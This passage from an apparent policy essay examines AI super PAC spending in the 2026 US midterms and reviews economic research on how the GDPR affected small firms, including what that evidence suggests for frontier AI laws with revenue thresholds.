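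The side that wanted more regulation seems to have spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. These totals leave out what the donors gave elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. People give to parties for many reasons, so not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI policy.

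Public First comes closer to Yandle's story than anything in the text of the bills, because Anthropic is funding a campaign by people who want its industry regulated. Yandle later described this kind of arrangement as one of several ways bootleggers and Baptists can work together. But the bootlegger's profit is missing, because Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, and the laws that Public First's candidates had written exempted most small competitors from their main duties.

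The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. When he lost in June, Andreessen Horowitz and its allies could claim a victory, but their opponents had spent nearly twice as much, so money explains the result only partly, at best.

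Both networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records for The Intercept in late October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleged that this breached disclosure rules. If it did, the public record of where the money went is incomplete.

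Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed were defeated. Across both parties, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

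A super PAC can also influence legislators it never spends money on. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, believes Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because a bill that a legislator quietly drops never reaches a vote. It can't have deterred every legislator, since California enacted two laws on AI auditors less than three months after Bores lost.

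## What European data protection law did to small firms

State AI laws are too new for anyone to tell whether they favour large companies, but Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and economists have studied it closely. It covers organisations of almost any size that handle personal data in the EU, including foreign ones that target people there. These organisations need a legal ground for using the data, such as consent. They must also collect no more data than they need, document how they use it, and let people see their own data and have it deleted.

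The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. A company with €50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €2 billion, while one with €20 million could be fined up to a whole year's revenue. In practice, regulators have been much gentler with small firms. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) cites a public list of 1,279 fines by September 2022. Most were €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

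### Which suppliers websites kept

Websites use outside companies, known as vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos. Many vendors receive visitors' personal data, so a website could reduce its legal risk under the GDPR by using fewer of them. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors on 27,303 popular websites. The researchers took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned these sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France.

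A week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The vendor market had also become 17% more concentrated, rising from 146 to 171 on an index that adds up the squares of all the vendors' percentage market shares. That is still low, since four equal vendors would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. In advertising, the score rose by 25%, from 348 to 436.

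Google's share of links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Google still lost links. If the total fell by 15%, Google lost about 6% of its links and the other vendors together lost about 19%. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly, so the law did not help large vendors in general.

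Most of this effect had disappeared by December 2018. The average number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less strict about complying when no penalties came. Some of the recovery could also be ordinary growth, since vendor use had risen by about 6% in the year before the law.

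The study compares the same websites before and after the deadline. It has no control group, because many sites outside Europe changed their behaviour too. It is convincing about the first week, since about three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline and no other likely cause fits that timing. It is much less convincing about December. It also has no data on whether small vendors closed or Google raised its prices.

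Other studies of tracking found less benefit to large companies, or none. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found that the average number of trackers from providers with a high market share fell by about two, while the number from small providers hardly changed, and concluded that concentration had not increased. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in tracking by apps in the British version of Google's store, where Google and Facebook remained dominant. The evidence for a gain to Google is therefore strongest for a few months in one market. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) goes too far when it cites the 17% rise in concentration as a sign that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged.

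Google's gain also isn't regulatory capture. Website owners decided which vendors to keep, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry's own actions shifted the policy.

### The apps that disappeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million in late 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

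Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the GDPR. They point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none (29.7% against 15.6%). In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed.

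Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first large clean-up of outdated apps. More than 600,000 apps had disappeared from its store by the end of April 2018, before the GDPR applied, accounting for nearly half of that year's decline. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank only slightly around the same time.

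The Oxford reply seriously weakens the claim about apps leaving the store. Google was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either that clean-up or the GDPR could explain why apps with sensitive permissions left at a higher rate. Apps from six countries outside Europe left at similar rates to European ones. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as the law's influence spreading worldwide, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern. The developer survey is better evidence that the GDPR removed some apps, though it can't explain the loss of a third of the store.

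The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half. That decline began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because both stores were already crowded. The study has no comparison group, so its data can't separate these explanations.

The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, so established developers had few customers to gain from their departure. The missing new apps could have mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the decline included apps that many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, assuming that the GDPR caused the whole decline and that the decline is permanent.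 The study didn't compare large developers with small ones, so it is only indirect evidence on whether the law favoured established firms.

### Investment, profits and innovation

Most studies of companies measure how European firms changed after May 2018 and subtract the change among similar firms elsewhere, often in the United States. If investment in European start-ups fell by 10% while investment in American ones rose by 5%, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of 15 percentage points. This estimate is accurate only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so any other shock that hit only Europe would look like an effect of the GDPR. American firms with European customers also had to comply, which would make the measured effect too small.

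Johnson's review concludes that the GDPR reduced profits and venture capital funding for technology firms, especially those that depended most on data, and that smaller firms suffered more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper, examined profits and sales across 35 industries because earlier research had mostly studied online activity and technology ventures. Profits reflect spending on lawyers and new software, which a count of apps or vendors would miss.

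Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR*, published in February 2026, is the most useful recent review. They expected to find modest effects at most, and criticised several widely discussed papers for serious flaws, but concluded that the law was on balance significantly reducing innovation in Europe.

In surveys of German firms by the research institute ZEW, the GDPR had no measurable effect on total innovation up to 2020, but it changed the kind of innovation. Sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of this shift. The effect is small and does not show that small firms closed, but a small annual loss could add up if it continued.

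These studies mostly measure what the law cost companies, which is only part of what a legislator needs to know. CNIL's *Event “GDPR: What Economic Impact?”*, a summary of a discussion the French data protection regulator held in 2025, makes this point and calls for research on the benefits. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in defending it, but the criticism is fair. A study of app numbers counts an app's closure as a loss even if the app closed because it could not operate without selling its users' locations, and many of those users might welcome the closure.

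### Fixed costs and thresholds

Compliance costs that are the same for every firm are hardest on the smallest. If a law costs every company $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million, and 50% for one that earns $20 million. The smallest of these would probably close or never start.

The GDPR imposes fixed costs, such as legal advice and a data protection officer, and costs that grow with the business, such as answering customers who ask to see their data. Yun (2024) also describes the indirect cost of operating with less data and perhaps less revenue. This can also be harder on a new firm, which has no existing customer data to use.

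A revenue threshold removes the burden on the smallest firms. The main duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company earning $20 million pays nothing to comply with them, which gives it a small advantage over its largest competitors.

But the threshold creates a sudden cost for a company that crosses it. If a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit, growing from $499 million to $501 million would add $400,000 in profit but $10 million in compliance costs. It would need $549 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did at $499 million.

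This is a minor problem for a fast-growing AI developer. If its revenue doubled every year, it would grow from $499 million to $549 million in about seven weeks. A company growing by 5% a year would take almost two years, and might prefer to turn customers away or split into two companies.

A company near the threshold might also sell itself to a larger competitor. A buyer whose compliance team could cover both businesses would save most of the $10 million a year, so the company would be worth more to the buyer than to its present owners. A threshold meant to help small firms could therefore encourage them to join the largest ones. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties over two or three years after a company crosses the threshold, or by applying the cheapest duties at a lower revenue.

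An exemption written into the law is also more dependable than a promise to make compliance easier for small firms. The GDPR requires authorities to consider these firms' needs when approving codes of conduct and certification schemes, which were supposed to reduce legal uncertainty. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the authorities made the procedures so complex that companies have hardly used them.

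### What carries over to AI

The GDPR is a poor guide to how American frontier AI laws affect small firms, because those laws cover only a few developers. Frontier AI also costs far more to enter than the markets where the GDPR affected small firms. Two people who planned to spend $20,000 on an app might give up if legal advice cost another $10,000. For a developer planning a $1 billion training run, an extra $10 million would add only 1% to the cost. It would add 10% to a $100 million run, which is more serious, but a start-up with little revenue would be exempt from SB 53's main duties.

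Because AI models are expensive to train, AI laws can deter only a small number of companies, but each loss matters more. Google's app store could lose thousands of new apps and still offer plenty of choice. If only ten companies could afford to challenge the leading AI developers, losing even one would noticeably reduce competition.

The GDPR is a better guide to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems than to the frontier laws. A company with ten employees can sell software that ranks job applicants without training a frontier model. Its duties under the AI Act would have a large fixed cost, much like the GDPR's, and many more firms will face that cost than under the frontier laws.

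Customers might behave the same way under both kinds of AI law. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept Google partly because a large vendor seemed legally safer or had a better product. A hospital might similarly choose a large AI developer with a published safety framework and an outside audit over a start-up that the law exempts from both. The exemption would save the start-up money without reassuring the hospital. Small developers would benefit more from a cheap, voluntary way to show that they meet the same standard, provided it was simpler to use than the GDPR's certification schemes.

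Estimates of what AI laws cost need the same scrutiny as estimates for the GDPR, starting with who produced them. Martin and von Grafenstein report that in 2024, 52% of firms surveyed by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. In ZEW's survey of firms in the information economy that year, 24% said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI. The two surveys asked different firms different questions, so the gap does not prove bias, but quoting only one figure would be misleading. Both figures are shares of firms, so they do not measure the cost in money.

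A useful estimate would also count only the costs that the law adds. If a developer already spends $8 million a year on safety tests and a law raises this to $10 million, the law costs it $2 million. A competitor that had done no testing would pay the full $10 million. Such a law would favour developers that already tested, whatever their size.

Researchers could prepare for the AI laws better than they did for the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had only one pre-deadline scan of the websites they studied, so they had to rely on other people's data to judge earlier trends. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, which leaves time to record how many companies sell such systems, how large they are and how much investment they attract.
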